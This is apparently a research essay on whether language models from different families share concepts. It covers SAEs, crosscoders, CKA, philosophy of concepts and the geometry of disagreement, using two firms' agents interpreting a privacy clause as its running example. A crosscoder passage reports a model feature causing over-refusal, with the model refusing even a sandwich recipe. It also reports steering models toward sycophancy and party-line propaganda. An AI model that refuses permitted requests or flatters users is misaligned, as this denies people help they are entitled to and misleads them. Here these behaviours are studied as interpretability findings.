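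Whether real networks learn natural latents is still an open question. Wentworth's 2021 plan was to simulate an environment, compute which summaries of it matter at a distance, train several kinds of model on it, and check whether the models had learned those summaries. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that nobody had run major experiments of this kind, since Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. The programme is also small, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research.

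In 2023, more general evidence on whether networks learn the same things was mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite findings that image networks often develop similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. They also cite an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda on networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups. These networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same sequence.

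The newer evidence from similarity scores is relevant to convergence, but it doesn't test the theory of natural latents. Two models could have a high neighbour overlap even if neither has a variable that makes the parts of its data independent. In their experiments on world models, Li, Ma and colleagues came closer to Wentworth's plan by training several models on simulated environments. But they measured only how alike the models became, and a test of the theory would also have to compare the models with summaries computed from the environment.

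### Are human values natural abstractions?

Chan, Lang and Jenner describe an "especially fortunate world" in which human values are themselves natural abstractions that most AI systems learn. Two agents would then share the human concept of serious harm. Wentworth makes a more modest argument in the AXRP interview. He says the things people care about, such as windows and trees, are abstractions, so a theory of abstraction would greatly narrow the search for what people value. This seems right, but two people can share the concepts of a window and a trespasser and still disagree about whether breaking the window was justified.

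In the discussion of the 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro*, one commenter argued that "trees" is more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice". What counts as a tree depends mostly on trees, while what counts as just also depends on people's social instincts, which are the product of a long evolutionary history that could have gone differently. An agent that studied only the situations people judge, and not the people judging them, might never arrive at the human concept of justice.

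The reply in that discussion was that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that no two of them are almost but not quite the same. Some people have no concept of snow, but two people who have one won't have slightly different ones. If this held for values, two agents with roughly the same idea of serious harm would have exactly the same idea. But Chan, Lang and Jenner note that none of the theorems shows discreteness, and it seems especially doubtful for "serious harm", because losses can be any size and an agent could draw the line anywhere among them, as with the bias of the coin.

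Limited capacity may also make values matter more. If an agent can keep all the information that is relevant elsewhere, its goals don't affect what it keeps. If it has to leave something out, the best summary depends on what the agent wants to do with it, as the first commenter also pointed out. For example, if two agents compress a long customer history into a few lines, the one looking for fraud might keep the payment dates and drop the health complaints, which the one assessing harm would need.

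The same discussion gives a legal example of how purposes shape concepts. American law traditionally treated landowners as owning everything above their land, to an indefinite height. With the arrival of aeroplanes, owners could have forbidden flights over their fields, and the law changed so that they couldn't. People redrew the boundary of ownership because they wanted both secure property and fast travel, not because they had discovered a new fact about land. The firms' lawyers might likewise redraw the boundary of "serious harm" after a new kind of fraud, and agents that had each learned the old boundary would have no reason to move it in the same way.

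A value-laden concept can still become natural in Wentworth's sense if enough people act on it. The first commenter observed that when influential agents use an otherwise unnatural abstraction, it becomes important for predicting events far away. Once courts apply a definition of serious harm consistently, an agent could infer it from court rulings, insurers' policies or companies' manuals, and would need to learn it to predict them. Experiments on current models' moral judgments could test whether they have learned such definitions and apply them alike. By this argument, the firms would do better to borrow a definition that courts already apply than to use a phrase that each agent has to interpret for itself.

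## Are individual concepts shared between models?

A similarity score can stay almost the same whether or not two models share the concept of a quasi-identifier. To compare a single concept, researchers have to find it in each model. They usually can't read it off one position in the vector, because each position tends to respond to many unrelated things. Instead, they break each vector into features, which are easier to interpret, and check whether the two models have the same ones.

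### Breaking a representation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few items from a long list. The list is its dictionary, and each item is a feature with its own direction in the model's vector space. The method assumes that a model fits in more features than its vectors have positions by letting the directions overlap, and that only a few features are active at a time. A common design turns a vector $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and these into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

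$$z=\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+c)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are constants. $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, ReLU turns negative scores into zeros, and TopK keeps only the $k$ highest. $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. With 32,768 features and $k=32$, each vector becomes a list of at most 32 active features.

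Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to percent signs, and another to adverbs like "often". A feature isn't necessarily a concept, because a model can encode a distinction without using it to group cases.

Two separately trained dictionaries list their features in arbitrary order, so researchers have to match the features. If both dictionaries belong to the same model, researchers can compare the features' directions. Directions in different models aren't comparable, so researchers run the same texts through both models and pair features whose strengths rise and fall together. They can also train one dictionary on both models, so that each feature has a single entry shared by both.

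### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting parameters, which ought to make their features easy to match. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose SAEs had dictionaries four times as large. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

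Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a representation, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for customer records, and another might have separate features for names, addresses and order histories. The two would hold much the same information, but their features would not match. Some older SAE designs agreed more from run to run, so the exact proportion of shared features depends on the method.

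Failing to find a feature's match in another model is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of four small language models and paired each feature with the one in another model whose strength correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.45. Two SAEs trained on the same model reached only 0.77, though this figure comes from one pair. Part of the mismatch between models therefore seems to come from the SAEs.

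### One dictionary for several models

A common dictionary avoids this problem. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) mapped four language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) into a common space. They trained the maps on about 1.4 million positions in web pages, instructions, code and mathematics problems. The maps were trained to recover each model's vector from its own point in the space and from the other models' points, and to place the models' vectors for the same text close together. They then trained one SAE on the common space, with 32 active features per input.

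On 4,096 new positions, Kim and colleagues took the features active in either of two models and computed the share active in both. This share averaged between 0.591 and 0.614, depending on the pair, whereas random choice would give about 0.001. An overlap of 0.6 means that about 24 of each model's 32 active features are the same. They later added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its own maps and leaving everything else fixed. Its overlaps with the other four were 0.602 to 0.613.

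These figures describe models that had already passed a compatibility test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidates and checked whether it could pick out the matching text among 4,096. The map succeeded at least 98% of the time for the four models they kept, and less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The overlaps therefore leave out the models most likely to differ. But failing the test doesn't prove that a model has different concepts. Ognev and colleagues were able to include a smaller Gemma model after correcting for the unusual size of its vectors.

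Their method, SharedSAE, trains one dictionary of 32,768 features on four models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used about 4 million positions in educational web pages. The dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' vectors, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. They also rebuilt a 2025 method for vision models, the universal sparse autoencoder, and trained it on the same language models and text. In this method, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and every model reconstructs its own vectors from the result.

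In the comparison below, each model selects its active features independently. The last column shows how many of the 50 positions that activate a feature most strongly are the same in two models. It covers an equal number of each method's most-used features.

| Method | Active features common to all four models (of 128) | Median correlation of a feature's strength between models | Strongest positions in common (of 50) |
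|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 58.9 | 0.79 | 33 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 49.5 | 0.00 | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, best match | – | 0.43 | 13 |

In the universal sparse autoencoder, the four models activate many of the same features for a typical word, yet the typical feature's strength in one model is unrelated to its strength in another. Both can be true because a small core of features is active very often. These features match across the models and dominate any average over words, while most features in the dictionary are rarer and match poorly.

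SharedSAE did better on rarer features. Even the least-used tenth of its features had more of their 50 strongest positions in common than the most-used tenth of the separately trained features. But those positions are a feature's clearest cases, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on borderline cases.

### How a shared dictionary can force a match

A shared dictionary has a limited number of entries, so merging similar features from two models saves space. Suppose model A has a feature for data that can't identify anyone, and model B has one for data with the names removed. Both features are active on mostly the same texts. Merging them reduces accuracy only slightly, because the reconstruction is wrong only on the few texts where they differ, such as tables of quasi-identifiers, which contain no names but can still identify people. The dictionary would then list the feature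 as shared, even though the agents would disagree about those tables.

Some of the agreement comes from how SharedSAE was trained. When Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that one model's features reconstruct the other models' vectors, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 in an early version, and the number of strongest positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10 of 50. Agreement also depends on how the active features are selected. SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, had a median correlation of 0.94 when features were selected jointly across models and zero when they were selected separately for each model, partly because separate selection brought many more features into use.

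Forcing can't explain all the shared features, because merging features that differ a lot would make the reconstructions much worse. SharedSAE retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained, so most of its shared features probably correspond to something similar in each model. But we would also expect a small loss if the merged features differed only in rare cases, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare words.

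### Features found in only one model

Other researchers look for differences. A crosscoder, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it, encodes several models' vectors for the same word into one sparse list of features, and then reconstructs each model's vector with that model's own directions. If a feature's direction has length $\|d_A\|$ in model A and $\|d_B\|$ in model B, its relative norm is

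$$R_A=\frac{\|d_A\|}{\|d_A\|+\|d_B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests one that only model A uses. One common training penalty can make shared features look exclusive. The training as a whole can also make exclusive features look shared, because it favours features that reduce the error for both models at once.

Most crosscoder studies compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models from different families. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. To counteract the crosscoder's bias towards shared features, they reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that could contribute to only one model. In tests on artificial data, this recovered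 more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives.

The exclusive features that they describe in detail are mostly political or concern company policy:

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, with narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending | Text that follows the party's position |
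| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Claims that the United States is superior |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal even of a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Identity as ChatGPT | Claims to be ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek model | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |

Weakening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS try to reproduce texts that it would normally refuse to, though it mostly made up their content. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used a separately trained linear map to translate the main features into the other model, but steering that model with the translated features did not reproduce the original effects.

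This is the most direct evidence that value-laden features can differ between model families, but it doesn't show that they differ more than other features do. Jiralerspong and Bricken first selected features whose automatic descriptions looked concerning, which favours political ones, and earlier work had led them to expect the ideological features. Most features in the reserved 5% reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs, with the broad Communist Party feature appearing in all of them, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three.

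They also caution that an exclusive feature shows only that the other model lacks that representation, not that it lacks the information. Llama can correctly state the Chinese Communist Party's position without having a single direction that pushes its answers towards that position. Similarly, both firms' agents might recognise a customer record while only one has a feature that makes it refuse to disclose the record.

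### Do matched features have the same effects?

Researchers test whether a feature influences a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's vectors and seeing how the output changes. If two models use a matched feature in the same way, steering along it should change both models' behaviour similarly.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour, found in Llama without the crosscoder. For each direction, they picked the shared features whose directions in Llama were most similar to it, then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophantic direction made it flatter the user much as Llama did. The crosscoder hadn't learned from these directions, so this is good evidence that the two models share some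 structure that affects behaviour.

Features from one model can also preserve most of the information another model needs for its predictions. When Ognev and colleagues replaced a model's vectors with reconstructions from another model's features, the model kept on average 94% of the predictive benefit that its original vectors provide over an uninformative average vector. Reconstructions from the model's own features kept 95% to 97%.

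The effects of single features agreed less between models than their meanings did. Ognev and colleagues scored how well a written description of each feature fitted the texts that activate it, and these scores correlated at about 0.93 between models. Scores for the feature's influence on the output correlated at only 0.37, and another test of effects gave a correlation of 0.48. Ognev and colleagues found examples where steering one feature moved all four models towards the same concept, but concluded that the effects of a shared feature still depend partly on the model.

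Kim and colleagues found something similar with a variant of model stitching. They translated one model's middle-layer vector for the last word and passed it to the upper layers of another model. The combination produced the same next word as the receiving model 72% to 88% of the time, more often than the two original models agreed with each other. When they passed a vector from Llama to Qwen for a text asking which AI model was answering, the combination's answer was Qwen. The experiment favours the receiving model, because that model kept its own vectors for all the earlier words. Still, a translated representation can be usable and lead to the receiving model's usual answer.

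### Which features have no match?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of features that two model families don't have in common. The 5% in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder is a design choice. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, with an ordinary "dense" model. It found 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 exclusive to the dense one, but these counts depend on the relative-norm cutoff the researchers chose.

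SharedSAE comes closest to estimating how many features models share. Of the roughly 13,600 features that at least one model used on more than 0.1% of words, 79% were used by all four models, 12% by two or three, and 8% by only one. The 8% may be too high, because only 22% of the features that seemed exclusive to one model in a sample of 20,000 words still did in a sample of 100,000. The estimate leaves out more than half of the dictionary, about 19,200 features, because no model used them often enough to meet the 0.1% threshold. A feature for quasi-identifiers would almost certainly be among them.

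The evidence on whether unmatched features are rarer is mixed. In SharedSAE, features whose strengths were almost unrelated between models were active a median of 76 times in 300,000 words, compared with 1,359 times for well-matched features. In the comparison of a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, features found only in the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared features, while those found only in the dense model were active less often. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features in one SAE had no counterpart in the others, but neither did a significant number of frequent ones. Their SAEs all came from a single model, so rarity can prevent a match even when there are no differences between models.

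No one seems to have measured whether unmatched features are more abstract. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, found that shared features whose directions differed between two models were often specific to one context and tied to a single word, which suggests that unmatched features are less abstract. But when Ognev and colleagues looked for shared features for 13 families of concepts, most candidates failed, some because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept itself. One of the features that passed was for positive or negative evaluation and worked in two languages. A feature for "harm" could fail by responding to any text about accidents or crime, whether or not anyone was hurt.

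## Do similar representations lead to the same judgements?

Suppose both firms' agents have a matching feature for harm that is active on mostly the same texts. They could still disagree about which losses are serious, because a judgement also depends on where each agent draws the boundary and how its later layers use the feature. Philosophers argued about a version of this problem in the 1990s, using much smaller networks.

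### Points, patterns and boundaries

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought of a neural network's layer as a map, and of a concept as a region on it. In a network that sorts faces into male and female, each face is a point on the map. Typical male faces cluster in one region, typical female faces in another, and ambiguous faces lie near the border between them. Matthew Brown, a former student of Churchland's, argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that this account applies just as well to language models, which map the patterns in human language.

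If concepts are regions in a space, two networks share concepts when the points in their spaces form the same pattern. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can be compared only within one space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. The proposal therefore seemed circular, because the original question was whether two networks mean the same thing.

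Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that nobody needs to know what the dimensions mean. They correlated the distances between points in one network with those in the other, much as representational similarity analysis (RSA) does. They trained tiny networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the light readings as decimals, as binary digits or in a third format, like species with different eyes. The distances correlated at more than 0.8 between networks with different formats and at more than 0.87 between networks with the same format. Networks with three to ten hidden units also matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.934 when the format was the same.

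This answers the objection about dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell had given every network the same colour labels. Their networks developed similar distances because they learned to give the same verdicts, whereas the two firms would have to infer the verdicts from the distances. Even shared labels didn't always produce similar distances. In a second experiment, the distances in networks that received light readings correlated at only about 0.3 with those in networks that received each sample's number in a colour-ordered list. Laakso and Cottrell put this down to shorter training.

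*Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* presses another of Fodor and Lepore's objections, that individuals with different histories know different things about the same subject. If agent A has processed years of fraud reports and agent B has not, their points for "customer record" may have different neighbours. We can't tell from distances alone whether the agents mean different things by the term or just know different facts about customers. The paper argues that the colour networks can't help Churchland's supporters with this problem.

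A further objection applies however well the distances match. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that expressions with similar meanings, unlike those with the same meaning, need not apply to the same things. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a comatose person is not dead. Things are also similar only in some respect, and it can matter which. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without, but it is more dangerous. Likewise, a table of postcodes and order totals looks much the same with birth dates added, but the added dates may make people identifiable.

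They also argue that similarity doesn't carry over reliably from single words to phrases such as "serious harm".

Fodor and Lepore seem right that similar concepts can't guarantee the same verdicts. But the firms may not need a guarantee, since they already employ people who sometimes disagree about a case. They need to know how often the verdicts would differ, which is partly a mathematical question.

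### What a representation is for

Even a perfect match between two representations doesn't determine what they represent. For example, a state that occurs in response to dogs, and also to horses in bad light, could mean "dog" or "dog or horse in bad light." Landau and Keren think the most promising answer is to tie a state's content to its function. If this state's function is to indicate dogs, it means "dog," and its occurrence in response to a horse is a mistake.

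Classical versions of the theory derive a state's function from evolution, which creates a problem for language models. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. On the classical theory, the duplicate's states would represent nothing because it has no evolutionary history, and the same would be true of a trained network's states. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can also acquire its function through learning and feedback. What the state represents then depends partly on the components that use it.

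If that's correct, identical vectors for a case could represent different things in two agents. Suppose both agents have a state that is active whenever a customer has lost a lot of money. Agent A's later layers use it to decide whether the clause permits a disclosure, but agent B's use it only to choose a sympathetic tone. Comparing the agents at the layer with this state would give a perfect score, but they would still treat the customer's records differently.

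### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far a network's representations can vary while its outputs stay the same. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps, so that an input $x$ has the hidden representation $W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$. As Kornblith and colleagues noted, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ leaves every output unchanged if the next layer undoes the invertible matrix $Q$. But the inner product between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$ changes from

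$$x_i^\top W_1^\top W_1x_j\quad\text{to}\quad x_i^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\,W_1x_j.$$

Unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, this generally changes which inputs the network represents as similar. A network can also encode information that its task doesn't need, as long as the next layer cancels it out. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden points into the shape of an elephant without making the network any worse at its task. In a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits, they also moved the representations of 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set.

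Ordinary training presumably never produces representations like those in the elephant example. Braun and colleagues prove that the task determines how similar a network's representations of different inputs are if the network solves it with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible representations and output weights. Networks of the second kind are also the ones that best withstand small random changes to their parameters. A network can perform well on new data or withstand noisy inputs without being of either kind. So if trained networks represent things alike, one reason may be that training tends to find solutions with small weights.

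Even in these well-behaved networks, the similarities don't determine the verdicts. Any linear map from inputs to outputs can be written as $USV^\top$, where $V$ holds the input directions that matter, $S$ their strengths and $U$ the output directions they lead to. In the network with the smallest weights, the similarity between two inputs is

$$x_i^\top V S V^\top x_j,$$

and $U$ doesn't appear in it. Suppose that an output of $+1$ means "disclose" and $-1$ means "withhold", and that a second network learned the opposite label for every case. Its map is $-USV^\top$. The two networks have identical similarities between inputs, so their centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1, and they disagree about every case.

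When models and people make similar judgments, we can't tell from those judgments alone which representation produced them. Avitan and Golan tested a flexible fitting method, and when it failed to identify the right vision model, its errors systematically favoured some models over others, even with 4.2 million judgments.

### When similarity does guarantee the same function

Another result seems to contradict all this. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that sufficiently similar representations always have the same function. They count two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input $X$ as similar only if neither contains any information about $X$ that the other lacks:

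$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$$

Now let $Y=f(X)$ be anything that can be computed from the input, such as whether a described loss exceeds 500 euros. If $Z_2$ adds nothing to what $Z_1$ reveals about $X$, it can't add anything about $Y$ either, so

$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$$

which is what they mean by having the same function for the task $Y$. The reverse doesn't hold. Two models might count vans equally well although one has discarded the vans' colours and the other their number plates.

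The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of "function". Braun and colleagues define a network's function as its outputs. Almudévar and Ortega define it as what an ideal final stage could work out from the representation, and they say explicitly that the outputs of actual final stages needn't match. The two networks with opposite labels satisfy Almudévar and Ortega's strict condition because both contain everything needed to choose the right label.

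The strict guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds for the firms, and published scores between language models, such as Murphy and Brostow's CKA of 0.78, fall far short of its condition. Even a score just below 1 would not be enough to guarantee the same judgements about a particular term. Almudévar and Ortega turn their condition into a practical score by measuring the share of each representation's variance that can be reconstructed from the other and taking the lower of the two shares. If a layer varies equally in 100 directions and 99 of them can be reconstructed perfectly, the score is 0.99, but the missing direction could be the one that distinguishes quasi-identifiers.

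Almudévar and Ortega tested the link on 58 vision models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. When their score was close to 1, one representation could almost always replace the other, after a trained conversion, and keep at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low scores also passed this test. CKA tracked the score closely in simple fully connected networks ($R^2=0.937$), though they describe it as only an empirical proxy. They compared models only within the same type of architecture and included no transformers, so the results may not carry over to language models.

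Given the measured scores, the firms are therefore closer to the situation Braun and colleagues describe, in which the similarity of two models' representations can vary independently of what the models compute. Training probably rules out the most extreme mismatches, but nobody has shown how many remain.

A more useful consequence of the theory is that two representations with the same information for a detailed task also have the same information for any coarser task derived from it. In the experiments, pairs of models that could replace each other for 100 classes of photograph could almost always do so for the 20 broader groups containing those classes. So two agents that represent the exact size of a loss equally well can tell equally well whether it exceeds a given limit, though they still have to use the same limit.

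### Similar on the problem, different in the answer

Language models provide a more direct test. For *Convergence Without Understanding*, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A quarter of the problems were in mathematics, and the rest covered science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They took each representation at the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything, and compared all 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models:

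| Problems | Average CKA | Average neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by at most 4 of the 14 models (201 problems) | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Solved by at least 10 of the 14 models (224 problems) | 0.830 | 0.584 |

These models were more alike on the problems they failed than on the problems they solved, the opposite of what one would expect if models became alike by representing the world accurately. The gap was about the same when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

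The CKA figures need some caution. Usama and Chang didn't apply null calibration, and each group has only about 200 problems, far fewer than the number of dimensions in a layer, so chance could account for a good part of both scores. The neighbour overlap is safer. With five neighbours per problem, chance would produce an overlap of about 0.025 in the harder group and 0.022 in the easier one, a difference much too small to explain the gap of 0.061. (An appendix gives the number of neighbours as ten, which would roughly double both chance scores and wouldn't change the conclusion.)

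Four models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern. Their representations were more similar on the 173 problems that none of them solved (CKA 0.962) than on the 100 that all of them solved (0.827). CKA tends to be higher when there are fewer problems, which would have raised the score for the solved group.

Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, while there are many good ways to answer a question about science. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. For everyday situations the gap was a negligible 0.007, so the main pattern comes from science and misconceptions. The clause is more like those subjects than arithmetic, since two agents could reach a sensible verdict on "necessary" in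 quite different ways.

The comparison closest to the firms' problem is between cases where two models gave the same answer and cases where they gave different answers. Average CKA was 0.906 when they agreed and 0.951 when they disagreed, and it was higher for disagreements in 83 of the 91 model pairs. The number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair, which affects uncalibrated CKA, so this doesn't establish that models disagree more when they are more alike. But there is no sign that higher CKA went with more agreement.

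This would make sense if models first encode a problem in similar ways and then answer it differently. Usama and Chang argue that they do. They divided each model's layers at a "decision" point and found an average CKA of 0.875 before it and 0.274 after it. A drop is plausible, but its size is doubtful. They placed the decision point at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The model may settle on its answer at a different layer. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers elsewhere in the paper, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

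Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly also predicted this for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that models share this information without using it much. However, the models could ignore information about whether an answer will be right and still rely on shared information about what the answer is.

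Their untrained networks had both a higher CKA and a higher neighbour overlap than the trained ones, with overlaps of 0.592 and 0.435 respectively on the full set of problems. Null calibration wouldn't remove this similarity if it is real but trivial. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore no evidence by itself that two models have learned the same concepts.

### How often similar concepts disagree

Simple geometry shows how much disagreement a given similarity allows. Suppose the two agents represent every case identically, the cases are spread evenly in all directions (an isotropic Gaussian distribution), and each agent has a concept direction for "serious harm". An agent applies the term if the inner product of the case with the agent's direction is positive, so the agent's boundary passes through the centre of the cases.

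If the two directions are at an angle $A$, only the plane that contains both of them matters, because moving a case at right angles to this plane changes neither verdict. Within the plane, each boundary is a line through the centre, and the two lines also cross at the angle $A$. The agents disagree about the cases in the two opposite wedges between the lines. The wedges take up $2A$ of the 360 degrees, so

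$$P(\text{disagree})=\frac{A}{180^\circ}$$

| Cosine between directions | Angle | Cases with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 25% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 14% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% |
| 0.9995 | 1.8° | 1% |

Even at a cosine of 0.9, these agents would give different verdicts on one case in seven. Paulo and Belrose counted two features as shared if their cosine was at least 0.7, and at 0.7 the agents would disagree on about a quarter of cases.

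Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, which greatly changes how often the agents disagree. Suppose the cases vary three times as much in the direction that separates the two concepts as along the first agent's own direction. At a cosine of 0.9, the agents then disagree on 31% of cases instead of 14%. If the cases vary only a third as much, the agents disagree on 5%. The firms would therefore need to know how the cases they expect are spread to translate a cosine into a rate of disagreement.

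A firm that measures only overall agreement can miss how often agents disagree about a rare term. Suppose the cases are still evenly spread and the cosine is still 0.9, but both boundaries are further out, so that each agent applies its term to only 1% of cases, as might happen with "quasi-identifier". The agents then disagree about only 0.9% of all cases, but each rejects about 46% of the cases that the other counts as quasi-identifiers.

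Agents can also disagree when their directions are identical. Suppose both rank losses on the same scale, that the losses are normally distributed, and that agent A calls a loss serious above 1.0 standard deviations from the mean while agent B does so only above 1.5. Agent A then applies the term to 15.9% of cases and agent B to 6.7%. The share of A's cases that B rejects is

$$\frac{0.159-0.067}{0.159}\approx 58\%$$

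The clause permits disclosures that prevent serious harm, so B would regard more than half of A's disclosures under this exception as breaches. CKA and the neighbour score would both be exactly 1, before and after calibration, because the cut-offs are not part of the representations they compare. Since a cut-off is a single number, the firms could find the gap by asking both agents about steadily larger losses. A difference in direction would be harder to find because it could lie anywhere among thousands of dimensions.

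## Do models agree on rare and abstract concepts?

Two of the clause's terms, the rare "quasi-identifier" and the abstract "necessary", could cause trouble even if both agents set every boundary in the same place. An average similarity score can hide a disagreement about either term. Some studies of rare words compare models with each other, but studies of abstract words mostly compare models with people. Comparisons with people mainly show whether an agent understands a term as the firms' lawyers do. They show much less about whether the two agents understand it alike.

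### Why a few examples may not be enough

Suppose "quasi-identifier" appears in only three of a model's training passages, and each gives a postcode as its example. The word could mean any postcode, any field that shows where someone lives, or any field that helps single out a person. All three meanings fit the passages, but only the last covers a job title.

If a learner starts with 1,024 candidate rules and each example eliminates half of those that remain, three examples leave 128 rules and ten leave one. Passages that repeat the same example eliminate far fewer. The remaining rule that a model adopts may depend on accidents of training, such as its random starting parameters, so two models could learn different rules even from the same three passages.

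A few examples can sometimes be enough to learn a concept. In Wentworth's account, babies learn "apple" from one or two because they start with a short list of likely meanings. Similarly, two models trained on a lot of text about privacy might both treat the third rule as the most natural. A passage that defines the term also gives a model more information than one that only uses it.

Still, some representations seem to need a minimum number of examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Merullo and colleagues that two language models, OLMo and GPT-J, formed linear representations of factual relations only when the subject and object had appeared together often enough in the training text. If the same is true of rare technical terms, one agent's model might have been trained on enough examples of "quasi-identifier" to form a linear representation of it, while the other's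 had not.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

The cleanest way to see how much accidents of training matter is to train the same model several times. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this comparison with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size they used five copies with the same design and training procedure but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. They then compared the copies' predictions of the next token at thousands of positions in a text:

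$$\mathrm{conv}(s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two copies. A value of zero means the copies make identical predictions, and lower values mean they differ more.

As they trained, the copies grew more alike, then less alike, then more alike again. At first they gave every token roughly the same probability, so they were alike only because none of them had learned anything. Between training steps 16 and 256 they learned how common each token is, and their predictions became much more similar. They then began to use context and drifted apart until about step 2,000, although every copy kept getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended up about as alike as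 they had started.

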